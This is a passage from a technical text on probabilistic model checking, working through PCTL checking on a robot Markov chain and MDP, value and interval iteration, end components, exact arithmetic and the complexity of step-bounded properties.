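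The first equation gives 0.5 · x(ledge) = 0.1, so x(ledge) = 0.2. Substituting this into the second gives 0.75 · x(start) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.005 = 0.105, so x(start) = 0.14. Under the mixed policy, the robot eventually falls with probability 0.14 from start and 0.2 from the ledge.

In general, let x contain the unknown probabilities of the undecided states, let A be the matrix of transition probabilities among those states, and let b contain each undecided state's probability of moving directly to a state whose own probability is 1. In matrix form, the equations are x = A·x + b. Subtracting A·x from both sides turns this into (I − A)·x = b, with I standing for the identity matrix. A program can solve these equations directly, for example by Gaussian elimination, or approximate the solution by repeated updates, which are the bounded computation with increasing n. For the state start, the updates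 give 0.116 after four steps and 0.1396 after ten, approaching 0.14.

The equations replace an infinite sum. On the ledge, the probabilities of falling at the first, second and third steps are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, and the full series adds up to 0.2. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give another example, Knuth and Yao's method for simulating a six-sided die with a fair coin. A six results from tails, tails, heads, or from that sequence with any even number of extra tails in front. The total probability of these sequences is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + … = 1/6. The program instead solves three equations in three unknowns. If x is the probability of eventually producing a six from the start, y the probability after one tails, and z the probability after two, then x = ½y, y = ½z and z = ½y + ½. The solution is z = 2/3, y = 1/3 and x = 1/6, which matches the sum.

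### Why the equations need the search

Suppose the program skipped the graph search and wrote an equation for every state except fallen. The equation for goal would be x(goal) = 1 · x(goal), since the robot never leaves goal, and every number satisfies it. If c is the number chosen for goal, the other two equations give:

x(ledge) = 0.2 + 0.8c

x(start) = 0.14 + 0.86c

Setting c = 0 gives the correct probabilities. Setting c = 1 gives all three states the value 1, as if the robot were certain to fall even after reaching the goal safely. The equations hold for every c from 0 to 1. The correct probabilities are the *least* solution (TU Graz lecture slides, 2021), but a standard equation solver is not guaranteed to return that one. The first graph search removes the ambiguity by fixing x(goal) at 0.

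After that search, only one solution remains. Katoen proves this by contradiction. Suppose there are two different solutions, and let d be their difference. The constants in b cancel, so d = A·d. Let m be the largest absolute value of any entry in d, which is above 0 because the solutions differ, and take an undecided state whose entry has that absolute value. This entry is a weighted sum of the entries at the state's undecided successors, with weights that add up to at most 1. The sum can reach absolute value m only if the weights add up to exactly 1 and each of these successors also has an entry of absolute value m. The same must then hold for their successors, and so on. But every undecided state has a route to Φ₂, and at the last undecided state on that route the weights add up to less than 1. This is a contradiction, so the two solutions must be the same.

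The proof uses only the first search, so Hölzl and Nipkow leave the second out of their procedure for "until" and get the probabilities of 1 by solving the equations. Practical tools still run the second search because it reduces the number of unknowns and gives those probabilities without rounding error.

### A nested formula

The program can now check the formula from the beginning of the section, ¬unsafe ∧ P≤0.65(F≤2 P>0.15(F unsafe)). The innermost path formula, F unsafe, has probability 0.14 from start, 0.2 from ledge, 0 from goal and 1 from fallen. The probability exceeds 0.15 only from ledge and fallen, so the program gives these two states a new label, say "risky".

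The formula F≤2 risky is an ordinary bounded "until". The states ledge and fallen are already satisfied and have the value 1, and goal remains at 0. The calculation for start is:

- 1 step: 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.505
- 2 steps: 0.25 × 0.505 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.63125

Since 0.63125 is below 0.65, the bound holds at start. The program then combines the sets:

| Subformula | States that satisfy it |
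|---|---|
| unsafe | fallen |
| ¬unsafe | start, ledge, goal |
| P>0.15(F unsafe) | ledge, fallen |
| P≤0.65(F≤2 P>0.15(F unsafe)) | start, goal |
| the whole formula | start, goal |

The two-step window limits only how soon the robot enters a risky state. Whether a state is risky depends on what may happen at any later time. With a three-step window, the value for start would be 0.25 × 0.63125 + 0.505 ≈ 0.663, and the whole formula would be false there.

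### Rounding

A small rounding error can change the result of a check when the probability equals the bound. On the ledge, the probability of a safe next step is exactly 0.9, so P≥0.9(G≤1 ¬unsafe) is true. If a program rewrites the formula as P≤1−0.9(F≤1 unsafe) and uses double-precision arithmetic, it computes 1 − 0.9 as 0.09999999999999998. The probability of an unsafe next step, 0.1, is larger than this, so the program wrongly reports that the formula is false.

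In a nested formula, a rounding error can grow. Suppose the inner bound in the robot's formula were 0.14 instead of 0.15. Start should not get the label "risky", because its probability is exactly 0.14 and does not exceed the bound. If rounding raised that value slightly above 0.14, start would get the label, and its probability of being in a risky state within two steps would jump from 0.63125 to 1. A user can notice this danger by comparing the probability of the inner path formula with the bound. Exact fractions avoid the problem but make the arithmetic slower.

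Hölzl and Nipkow proved the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They showed that the algorithm always returns a result and that the result is exactly the set of states that satisfy the formula. They have since extended the work in *Markov Models* (2025), which also covers MDPs and continuous-time Markov chains. The PCTL proof concerns exact real numbers, so it does not rule out rounding errors or programming mistakes in tools such as PRISM. To catch such errors, Hölzl and Nipkow suggest that a fast, conventional model checker could output a certificate with each answer, and a small verified program could check it.

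## Lowest and highest probabilities when actions can be chosen

On an MDP, a PCTL bound must hold under every policy. There are infinitely many policies, but the model checker computes only one probability per state. For an upper bound such as P≤p(φ), this is the highest probability of φ under any policy, and for a lower bound such as P≥p(φ), it is the lowest.

Strict bounds work the same way because, as Katoen notes, some policy in a finite MDP attains the maximum and some policy the minimum. If policies could approach a probability of 0.1 without reaching it, P<0.1(φ) would be true even though the supremum was 0.1.

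Only the step for P differs from the procedure for Markov chains. For the robot at start, the results derived below answer three typical questions:

| Formula | Question | Deciding number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P≤0.1(F unsafe) | Does every policy keep the risk of a fall to 0.1? | highest risk, 0.3 | false |
| P≥0.9(G ¬unsafe) | Does every policy stay safe with probability 0.9? | lowest probability of safety, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | false |
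| ¬P>0.1(F unsafe) | Does some policy keep the risk to 0.1? | lowest risk, 0.02 | true |

For "next", the program adds up each action's transition probabilities into Sat(Φ) and takes the smallest or largest sum. The two forms of "until" require more computation.

### With a step limit, the best action can change

For Φ₁ U≤n Φ₂, the program sorts the states into satisfied, failed and undecided, as it does for a chain. In an undecided state with n steps left, it computes the average over the next states for each available action and keeps the smallest:

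xₙ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₙ₋₁(s′), summed over all s′

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value in terms of its successors' values under the best action. Replacing min with max gives the highest probability.

A more complicated policy cannot achieve a lower probability. Suppose the values for n − 1 steps are correct. Whatever action a policy takes first, it arrives in some state s′ with n − 1 steps left, and from there it cannot bring the probability below xₙ₋₁(s′). Its overall probability is therefore at least the average of xₙ₋₁ over the states that action can lead to, weighted by their transition probabilities. Choosing the first action at random gives a weighted average of these values, which is never below the smallest of them. A policy attains the minimum by first taking the action with the smallest average and then continuing optimally.

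For the robot's risk of a fall, F≤n unsafe, the calculation gives:

| Steps left | Detour | Shortcut | Lowest risk at start | Careful | Dash | Lowest risk at ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.3 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 0.0175 | 0.175 | 0.0175 | 0.1875 | 0.3 | 0.1875 |

For example, with three steps left, the detour's risk is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.015. The shortcut's risk is always the ledge's lowest risk with one fewer step left.

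The detour is safer than the shortcut unless only one step is left, when the shortcut looks safer because the danger on the ledge lies outside the window. The policy with the lowest four-step risk therefore takes the detour up to three times and, if the robot is still at start, takes the shortcut on the last step. As Forejt and colleagues describe, the program can construct such a policy by recording the best action for each state and number of steps left.

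No memoryless policy achieves the minimum risk of 0.01 with two steps left. Always taking the detour has a risk of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.015, and randomly choosing the shortcut some of the time raises the risk further.

The minimum is correct for a two-step window, but the policy that achieves it is poor if the robot keeps going afterwards. Half the time the robot ends up on the ledge, where even careful steps eventually lead to a fall with probability 0.2. Its total risk is then 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11, more than five times the long-run risk of always taking the detour.

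The highest risk at ledge is 0.3 for every n, since the dash always has the greater risk. At start, the highest risk is 0.01 with one step left, because only the detour can cause an immediate fall, and 0.3 with two or more steps left.

### Without a step limit, one action per state is enough

The equation for the unbounded "until" is the same without the step counter:

x(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

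As with chains, a graph search first finds the states whose value is 0. For the minimum, the search starts with the target states and repeatedly adds every state that satisfies Φ₁ and in which *every* action has a possible transition into the set. Each state left outside has a policy that avoids the target with certainty. For F unsafe, this is the backward search that Alshiekh and colleagues used to build the original shield. For the maximum, the search requires only that *at least one* action has such a transition, so no policy can reach the target from the states left outside.

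In the robot example, both searches leave only goal outside. With x(goal) = 0 and x(fallen) = 1, the equations for the lowest risk are:

x(ledge) = min(0.5 · x(ledge) + 0.1, 0.3)

x(start) = min(0.5 · x(start) + 0.01, x(ledge))

Their solution is x(ledge) = 0.2 and x(start) = 0.02.

Without a step bound, the problem is the same each time a state is revisited, so there is no reason to choose a different action. This is easy to prove for the minimum. Let x be the vector of lowest probabilities, and let a memoryless policy pick, in each state, an action that attains the minimum in the equation. Then x solves the equations of the Markov chain induced by this policy. The policy's probabilities are the least solution of those equations, so they are at most x. They also cannot be below x, which is the minimum over all policies, so they equal x.

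The robot has only four policies of this kind:

| At start | At ledge | Risk from start | Risk from ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| detour | careful | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| detour | dash | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| shortcut | careful | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| shortcut | dash | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The policy "detour, careful" gives the minimum in both states, and "shortcut, dash" gives the maximum of 0.3 in both. The mixed policy from the previous section has a risk of 0.14 from start, which is between the two.

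One action per state also suffices for the maximum, but picking any action that attains the maximum in the equation may not achieve it. Suppose the robot could also wait at start, which leaves it there with probability 1. The highest risk at start is still 0.3, and waiting attains this value in the equation because a robot that waits once can still take the shortcut and dash. But a robot that always waits never falls. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by computing the values step by step from 0 and changing the recorded action only when the value strictly increases. Waiting never raises the value, so it never replaces the shortcut.

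### Linear programming and policy iteration

Listing all the memoryless policies works for four, but 100 states with two actions each have 2¹⁰⁰ of them. A linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a sum subject to linear inequalities, avoids the list. Each action contributes one inequality. For the robot's lowest risk, the program is to maximize x(start) + x(ledge) subject to:

- x(start) ≤ 0.5 · x(start) + 0.01 (detour)
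- x(start) ≤ x(ledge) (shortcut)
- x(ledge) ≤ 0.5 · x(ledge) + 0.1 (careful)
- x(ledge) ≤ 0.3 (dash)

The program maximizes the sum to find the lowest risk because each action sets an upper limit on a state's value, and the lowest risk is the largest value within all these limits. The detour's inequality simplifies to x(start) ≤ 0.02 and the careful step's to x(ledge) ≤ 0.2, which gives the solution. For the highest risk, the inequalities are reversed and the program minimizes the sum. The dash then requires x(ledge) ≥ 0.3 and the shortcut requires x(start) ≥ x(ledge), so both values are 0.3.

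A linear program can give exact answers, but *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that this approach often performs worse than the alternatives on systems with more than a few thousand states.

Policy iteration starts with any memoryless deterministic policy, computes its probabilities by solving the equations of its Markov chain, and then checks in each state whether taking a different action once and then following the old policy would do better. Suppose the robot starts with "shortcut, dash", which has a risk of 0.3 in both states. One detour followed by the old policy has a risk of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.16, and one careful step followed by the old policy has a risk of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.25. Both are below 0.3, so the new policy is "detour, careful". Its risks are 0.02 and 0.2, and no single change improves on them, so the algorithm stops.

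The algorithm changes an action only if the improvement is strict, so no policy can come up twice. Since there are finitely many policies, the algorithm must stop. It usually needs few rounds. Forejt and colleagues tested it on eight problems with between about 166,000 and 1.9 million states, and it examined between 1 and 52 policies. But it was no faster overall than a good version of value iteration, because evaluating each policy takes time.

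### Value iteration and when to stop

Value iteration repeats the bounded calculation for larger and larger n until the values hardly change. For the robot at start, it produces 0, 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175 and so on, approaching 0.02. Gauss–Seidel value iteration, a common variant, uses each new value in the same round rather than the next. On a model of a consensus protocol, Forejt and colleagues found that this reduced the rounds needed from 70,681 to 35,403.

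For a formula with a step limit of n, the program stops after exactly n updates. For an unbounded formula, the usual rule is to stop when no value has changed by more than a small tolerance, often 0.000001. A small change does not guarantee a small error in general, but the rule works for the robot because, from the second update on, each change at start equals the remaining error.

Suppose a pump breaks with probability 0.0000005 at each step, reaches the end of its service life with the same probability, and otherwise keeps running. It eventually breaks with probability 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and its first update gives 0.0000005. This change is below the tolerance, so the program stops and reports 0.0000005 as the risk. If the program instead measures the change relative to the current value, it stops after about 693,000 updates and reports 0.25, still only half the true probability.

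The problem also occurs in real tools. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small MDP in which the highest probability of reaching the target is 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.000001, both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) recommends value iteration as a sensible default, preferably in an optimistic version described below. But on the paper's 80 benchmark problems, plain value iteration gave five wrong results in Storm and seven in mcsta, another model checker.

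Values that start at 0 approach the true probabilities from below, so stopping early gives underestimates. This is a cautious error if the target is the goal, but if the target is a fall, the program underestimates the risk and may report that a dangerous system is safe.

Discounting would remove the difficulty. With a discount factor below 1, each update shrinks the error by at least that factor, so the size of the last change bounds the remaining error. But discounting would also give late falls less weight than early ones, while the formula F unsafe counts them all equally.

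### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1 in every undecided state. The first run stays below the true value and the second stays above it. For the robot's lowest risk, the two runs give these intervals:

| Updates | Start | Ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.51 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.265 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.015 to 0.1425 | 0.175 to 0.225 |
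| 4 | 0.0175 to 0.08125 | 0.1875 to 0.2125 |

The program stops when the interval is narrower than 2ε and returns the midpoint, which guarantees an error below ε. It can stop sooner if it only has to compare the value with a threshold. After four updates, for instance, the interval is enough to show that some policy keeps the risk at start below 0.1.

The guarantee can require a lot of computation. Quatmann and Katoen report that interval iteration gave a correct answer in both PRISM and Storm on the MDP for which the tools had returned 0.7248, but needed about 300,000 updates.

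Their own method, sound value iteration, obtains tighter bounds by also tracking how much probability is still undecided. For a Markov chain, let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching the target from s within k steps, and let yₖ(s) be the probability of still being undecided after k steps. Let u be the highest eventual probability from any undecided state, and let s be a state that attains it. A run from s either reaches the target within k steps or is still undecided, and in that case its chance of reaching the target later is at most u. Therefore:

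u ≤ xₖ(s) + yₖ(s) · u, which gives u ≤ xₖ(s) / (1 − yₖ(s))

The state that attains the maximum is unknown, so the program uses the largest of these fractions over all undecided states as its upper bound. By the same reasoning, the smallest fraction is a lower bound. The pump has only one undecided state, so a single step gives the exact answer, 0.0000005 / (1 − 0.999999) = 0.5.

In an MDP, the actions that look best over k steps may not be best in the long run, so the fractions for those actions alone could give an upper bound that is too low. The algorithm therefore also computes how far it can lower the bound before a different action might become the better choice, and lowers it no further than that. On 130 benchmark problems, Quatmann and Katoen measured an average speed-up of about 20 percent over interval iteration.

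Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) observe in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that plain value iteration is usually right but lacks a proof. Their method runs value iteration until the usual stopping rule applies, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tests the guess with one more update. If no value rises, the guess is a true upper bound, because further updates can only lower the values, which converge to a solution of the equations, and the true probabilities are the least solution.

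After four updates, the robot's values are 0.0175 for start and 0.1875 for ledge. Adding 0.02 gives guesses of 0.0375 and 0.2075, which one update lowers to 0.02875 and 0.20375. Both values fell, which proves that the guesses are upper bounds. Adding only 0.01 would give 0.1975 for ledge, which the update would raise to 0.19875. The guess would then fail, and the program would improve the lower values and try again. The test also detects the error in the pump example, where a guess of 0.0000015 rises to about 0.000002, which shows that the program stopped too early.

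In most of Hartmanns and Kaminski's tests, the proof added less than 50 percent to the running time of plain value iteration. Their method is not guaranteed to stop, but it did on every model they tried. In the later comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues, none of the three methods was clearly the fastest. In Storm, interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 of the 80 problems within 15 minutes, and none of the three methods gave a wrong result.

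### End components

An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, that lets an agent stay in the set forever and reach any state in it from any other. In the robot example, the only end components are goal and fallen, each on its own. If the robot can also wait at start, then start with the action "wait" is a third.

Such sets can prevent the upper values from coming down. With waiting allowed, the equation for the highest risk at start is:

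x(start) = max(0.5 · x(start) + 0.01, x(ledge), x(start))

Every number from 0.3 to 1 solves the equation. The lower run of interval iteration reaches 0.3, but the upper run starts at 1 and stays there because waiting preserves the start state's current value. The interval therefore never becomes narrower than [0.3, 1]. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the upper bound in such cases is often no better than 1.

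The remedy is to merge each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that lead out of it. This does not change the highest probability, because the agent can move around inside the component until it reaches the state with the best exit. For the robot, merging deletes "wait". If the robot could move back and forth between two rooms, the two rooms would become one state with the exits of both. Interval iteration and sound value iteration need this step for maximum probabilities. Optimistic value iteration often works without it, but the extra solutions add cases in which it never stops.

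Computing the lowest risk does not require merging end components. If an end component contains no unsafe state, a policy can stay in it forever, so the lowest risk there is 0 and the graph search has already found it. Policy iteration also needs this search. With waiting allowed, the lowest risk at start is 0, but without the search, policy iteration could get stuck on the detour, which has a risk of 0.02, because waiting once and then taking the detour has the same risk and so does not count as an improvement.

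### Thresholds and exact fractions

In a nested formula, stopping too early can do the same damage as rounding, by putting a state in the wrong set. Consider this requirement for the robot at start:

P≤0.5(F P>0.19(F unsafe))

The inner formula is true in a state if the probability of a fall is above 0.19 under every policy, so checking it requires only the minimum probability. The minimum at ledge is 0.2, so ledge belongs to the set of states where the inner formula is true, along with fallen. The outer formula requires that no policy reach this set with probability above 0.5. The shortcut leads to ledge with probability 1, so the outer formula is false.

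Suppose the program uses plain value iteration with a tolerance of 0.02. It stops after four updates with a value of 0.1875 at ledge. This is below 0.19, so the program leaves ledge out of the set and only fallen remains. The highest probability of reaching fallen is 0.3. An error of 0.0125 in the inner value therefore changes the outer value from 1 to 0.3, and the program reports that the requirement is true.

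Interval iteration can prevent this, but it must produce a narrow interval for every state, not only the initial one. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) does this for nested formulas and counts a state as satisfying a bound only if its whole interval does. Rounding can also push a computed bound past the true value unless the program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) presents an implementation whose formal correctness proof covers floating-point arithmetic.

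Narrowing the interval cannot settle the comparison if the probability equals the threshold. If the inner bound were 0.2 instead of 0.19, the interval for ledge would contain 0.2 after every update, so an exact calculation would be needed to show that the probability is not greater than 0.2.

If the transition probabilities are fractions, so are the lowest and highest probabilities, because they solve the linear equations of some memoryless policy. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) points out that policy iteration gives exact results if the program uses exact arithmetic both to evaluate each policy and to look for improvements. Linear programming also gives exact results in exact arithmetic. Rational search takes the approximate result of value iteration, finds a simple fraction nearby, and tests it in the equations. From 0.1998 at ledge, for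 example, it might try 1/5, which is correct because min(1/2 × 1/5 + 1/10, 3/10) = 1/5. If the test fails, the program continues with value iteration and tries again. The program has to merge end components first, because otherwise a wrong fraction could also pass the test.

Policy iteration and linear programming are no longer exact when they use ordinary floating-point numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues show this with an MDP that has two rows of n states, one leading to the target and the other to a dead end. In each state, the agent can try to advance, which sends it back to the beginning half the time, or jump, which ends the run immediately with a 50 percent chance of success. The highest probability of success is 2/3, but the benefit of advancing builds up so slowly that jumping appears equally good. Nine floating-point linear programming solvers were correct only up to a limit on n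 that ranged from 18 to 34 depending on the solver, and policy iteration was correct only up to n = 20. For larger n, they returned a probability of about 1/2. Storm found the correct answer using exact arithmetic but took longer.

Policy iteration can also end with an error much larger than ε, even if the program evaluates each policy to within ε. Hartmanns and colleagues prove this with an example in which switching actions would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, but using the better action once and then following the old policy brings almost no gain. An evaluation error of ε hides that gain, so the algorithm stops at 0.1.

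Exact arithmetic is slow because the numerators and denominators can become very long. Rational search solved only 25 of the 80 benchmark problems within the time limit. Exact policy iteration solved 27 when it treated each model as a whole and 50 when it split the model into parts and solved them one at a time. It solved even more when it started from a policy suggested by a quick run of value iteration. The answer is still exact, because the approximate values only determine where the search begins.

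## Running time in formula size, model size and horizon

The time needed to check a PCTL formula depends on the length of the formula, the size of the model and the largest step limit. For a finite Markov chain, Katoen gives the bound:

O(poly(size) · n_max · |Φ|)

Here |Φ| is the number of logical and temporal operators in the formula Φ, and n_max is the largest step limit in any bounded "until", or 1 if there is none. The model's size is the number of states plus the number of transitions with nonzero probability, and poly(size) is a fixed polynomial in that size, such as its cube. The O means the bound ignores constant factors. *Model Checking MDPs* (Katoen, 2011) gives a bound of the same form for MDPs, with a different polynomial.

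For example, the nested formula ¬unsafe ∧ P≤0.65(F≤2 P>0.15(F unsafe)) has six operators: ¬, ∧, two P and two F. Its largest step limit is 2. The robot's chain under the mixed policy has four states and nine transitions, so its size is 13.

### Deriving the bound

The program evaluates each node of the parse tree once, for all states together. The running times for nested formulas therefore add up instead of multiplying, so the total time is linear in |Φ|.

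The work at a node depends on its operator. Let N be the number of states, K the number of state-action pairs and M the number of transitions, counted separately for each action. Up to constant factors, the work is:

| Operator | Markov chain | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| ¬, ∧ | N | N |
| X | M | M |
| U≤n | n · M | n · M |
| U | graph search, then up to N³ for the equations | graph search, then a linear program with up to N unknowns and K inequalities |

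A bounded "until" needs n passes over the transitions. On an MDP, each pass also compares the actions in each state, but this does not change the order of magnitude of the running time because there are never more state-action pairs than transitions. For an unbounded "until", the graph search takes time linear in the size of the model, and solving the equations or the linear program takes most of the time.

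For a chain, the rows add up to at most |Φ| · (n_max · M + N³), up to a constant factor. This is tighter than the general bound, which multiplies the whole polynomial by n_max, because the step limit adds running time only for the bounded operators. If a formula contains one "until" with a limit of 1,000 and one without a limit, the program solves the equations only once.

On an MDP, the linear program takes the place of the equations, and there are algorithms that solve linear programs in polynomial time.

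Value iteration has no such guarantee for an unbounded "until". For the pump from the previous section, it needs about 4.6 million updates to come within 1 percent of the true risk of 0.5. Adding a zero after the decimal point in both of the pump's probabilities of 0.0000005 makes each one digit longer but multiplies the number of updates by about ten. Solving the pump's equation takes one division, however many zeros there are. Tools still use value iteration because most models need far fewer updates and each update takes little computation.

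### A model with a million states

An MDP with one million states, five actions per state and four possible successors per action has 20 million transitions. One pass takes 20 million multiplications, 15 million additions and 4 million comparisons, or 39 million operations in total. The table compares these passes with direct elimination on a system of a million equations, for a computer that performs a billion operations per second.

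| Computation | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded until, n = 10 | 390 million | 0.4 seconds |
| Bounded until, n = 1,000 | 39 billion | 39 seconds |
| Elimination, treating the matrix as dense | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ | 21 years |

The last row is for an unbounded "until" on the chain of a single policy. Gaussian elimination takes about ⅔ · N³ operations if the program treats every entry of the matrix as nonzero. A dense matrix with 10¹² entries would also need 8 terabytes of memory at 8 bytes per entry, whereas the 20 million transitions of the MDP fit into about 240 megabytes, including the index of each transition's target state.

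Almost all entries in the matrix are zero, and real solvers use this to make elimination much faster than 21 years on many models. But elimination creates new nonzero entries, so the saving is hard to predict. Repeated updates don't change the matrix, and each takes as long as one pass of a bounded "until". Forejt and colleagues counted 70,681 rounds of value iteration on the consensus protocol, which was a slow case. The same number of rounds on the million-state MDP would take about 46 minutes.

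The passes need little memory beyond the model, because each uses only the values from the previous pass. Recording the best action for every state and every number of steps left takes more memory. With n = 1,000, that is a billion entries, or a gigabyte at one byte each. A program can avoid most of this storage by saving the values after every 32nd pass and recomputing the passes in between as needed, which roughly doubles the running time.

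### Why the program does not list the runs

If every state has b possible successors, up to bⁿ runs of n steps start in the same state. In the weather model, where every day is either dry or wet, there are 2²⁰ possible sequences for the next 20 days, more than a million. The step-by-step computation needs only 40 values, one for each combination of state and number of days left, instead of the probability of every sequence.

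The saving comes from the Markov property. Many sequences lead to a dry day with five days left, but the probability of what happens next is the same for all of them, so the program computes it once. This is called dynamic programming. In the million-state MDP, each step offers 20 combinations of action and successor, so about 10¹³ sequences of ten steps start in a single state. The ten passes evaluate 200 million transitions and give the answer for all million states.

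The number of possible runs does not always grow exponentially with their length. The robot can't return to start after leaving it, and it never leaves goal or fallen, so the mixed policy allows only (n + 1)² runs of n steps, or 121 for n = 10. But a program can't rely on this, because the number grows exponentially whenever a run can keep returning to a state where it can branch.

A shield that lacks a transition table may have to enumerate sequences of actions. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) describes a shield for video games built using only an emulator, a program that runs the original game. Before each move, the shield plays out every sequence of moves up to a fixed length and labels each as safe or unsafe. The agent then takes its preferred action among those the shield found safe.

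The games have 18 actions, so there are 5,832 action sequences of length 3, about 1.9 million of length 5 and 3.6 trillion of length 10. Looking three steps ahead removed every violation of the properties that Giacobbe and Kroening considered simple, such as not letting a gun overheat. Other violations have much earlier causes, such as a throw in the bowling game that misses all the pins hundreds of frames later. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the computational overhead is substantial even with a horizon of 5.

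Enumeration has the advantage of visiting only states near the current one. A table of all possible states would be too large to store, because an Atari game keeps most of its state in 128 bytes of memory, which can have 2¹⁰²⁴ different contents. If the shield could detect when two sequences lead to the same emulator state, it could explore that state only once for each number of steps left. This would be dynamic programming over the states reachable within the horizon, and its running time would depend on how often different sequences lead to the same state.

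### A horizon written in digits

Doubling n doubles the number of passes, so the running time is linear in the horizon. However, complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, and by that measure the running time is exponential, because n is written in digits in the formula. Changing U≤1000 to U≤10000 adds only one digit to the formula but makes the computation take ten times as long.

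*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) calls such algorithms pseudo-polynomial, meaning that their running time is polynomial in the value of a number but not in the length of its encoding. If n is written in unary, as a row of n marks, the input is at least n symbols long, so the running time is also polynomial in the input length. Katoen's bound is polynomial in this unary sense, and he adds that n is small in practice.

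The same distinction matters for timed PCTL, a relative of PCTL with explicit time limits. Hansson's model-checking algorithm took exponential time, measured in the size of the formula, the size of the system and the value of the explicit time. Beauquier and Slissenko (1998), in *Polytime model checking for timed probabilistic computation tree logic*, proved that polynomial time is enough in the general case. In Hansson's measure, a limit of 1,000 counts as 1,000, not as four digits. Under that measure, their theorem does not conflict with the hardness results for horizons written in binary.

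**Repeated squaring on chains.** For a Markov chain, a program can take far fewer than n steps. A bounded "until" multiplies a vector by the same matrix n times, so the program can compute the matrix's second, fourth and eighth powers by squaring, and so on. In the robot's chain under the mixed policy, squaring the matrix once gives these two-step probabilities:

| From | to start | to ledge | to goal | to fallen |
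|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.50625 | 0.05625 |
| ledge | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Squaring again gives the probability of a fall from start within four steps: 0.0625 × 0.05625 + 0.375 × 0.15 + 0.05625 ≈ 0.116. Four separate updates give the same result. For n = 1,000, nine squarings and a few products with a vector are enough.

Repeated squaring is usually slower on large chains because, as Katoen points out, the powers of a sparse matrix are much less sparse. If each of a million states has four successors, a state may have 16 successors at distance two, 256 at distance four and 65,536 at distance eight. The next squaring can fill the whole matrix. Squaring a full matrix by the ordinary method takes 10¹⁸ multiplications, compared with 4 billion for a thousand plain passes over the chain. If the matrix fills up, squaring is faster only for horizons above roughly ten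 trillion steps.

Counting operations also does not account for the length of the numbers. A probability that halves at every step is 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ after a thousand steps, and its exact denominator has 302 digits. Repeated squaring reduces the number of multiplications to about log n, but the number of digits in exact values can still grow in proportion to n. Floating-point numbers avoid this growth by rounding.

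**Binary horizons on MDPs.** Squaring does not work on an MDP, because the program takes a minimum or maximum between multiplications. The best action can change with the number of steps left, as it does for the robot at start, so there is no single matrix to square. In *Solving h horizon stationary markov decision problems*, Tseng notes that neither dynamic programming nor linear programming solves the finite-horizon problem in time polynomial in the length of the input. His algorithm takes time proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, but only for MDPs that satisfy a stability condition, and its worst case is still exponential.

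Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that no algorithm can do much better in general. They showed that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether a given action is an optimal first step towards reaching a target within n steps, with n written in binary. This means that the problem can be solved in exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. Some of those problems are known to need more than polynomial time, so this one does too, without any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

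The proof uses value iteration to simulate computation. Suppose an action leads to each of two states with probability ½. The action's value is then half the sum of the two states' values, and choosing the best action takes the maximum of several such half-sums. Apart from the factor ½, one pass of value iteration therefore runs a short program made of additions and maxima, and n passes run it n times. Balaji and colleagues show that repeating such a program enough times can simulate any computation that takes exponentially many steps. The horizon sets the number of repetitions, and even an exponentially large horizon can be written in binary with polynomially many bits.

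Checking a PCTL formula is a slightly different problem, because it only requires deciding whether the best probability meets a given bound. Balaji and colleagues leave the complexity of this threshold problem open for expected rewards with a binary horizon, so their theorem does not show that checking P≤p(F≤n unsafe) on an MDP requires exponential time. The theorem is closer to the problem of choosing between actions, which requires finding the best action and not only deciding whether a probability exceeds p.

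Haase and Kiefer studied models in which every transition has a cost, written in binary, and asked whether the total cost stays within a budget with at least a given probability. A step limit is the special case in which every step costs 1. On Markov chains, the general problem can be solved in polynomial memory, and *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (2016) places it in the counting hierarchy, a potentially smaller class. But the problem is NP-hard even on chains without cycles, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. On MDPs, it is EXPTIME-complete if the requirement can combine several budget limits. With a single limit, Haase and Kiefer could not rule out that polynomial memory is enough. The upper bounds carry over to step limits, but the lower bounds do not automatically, because their proofs use large costs.

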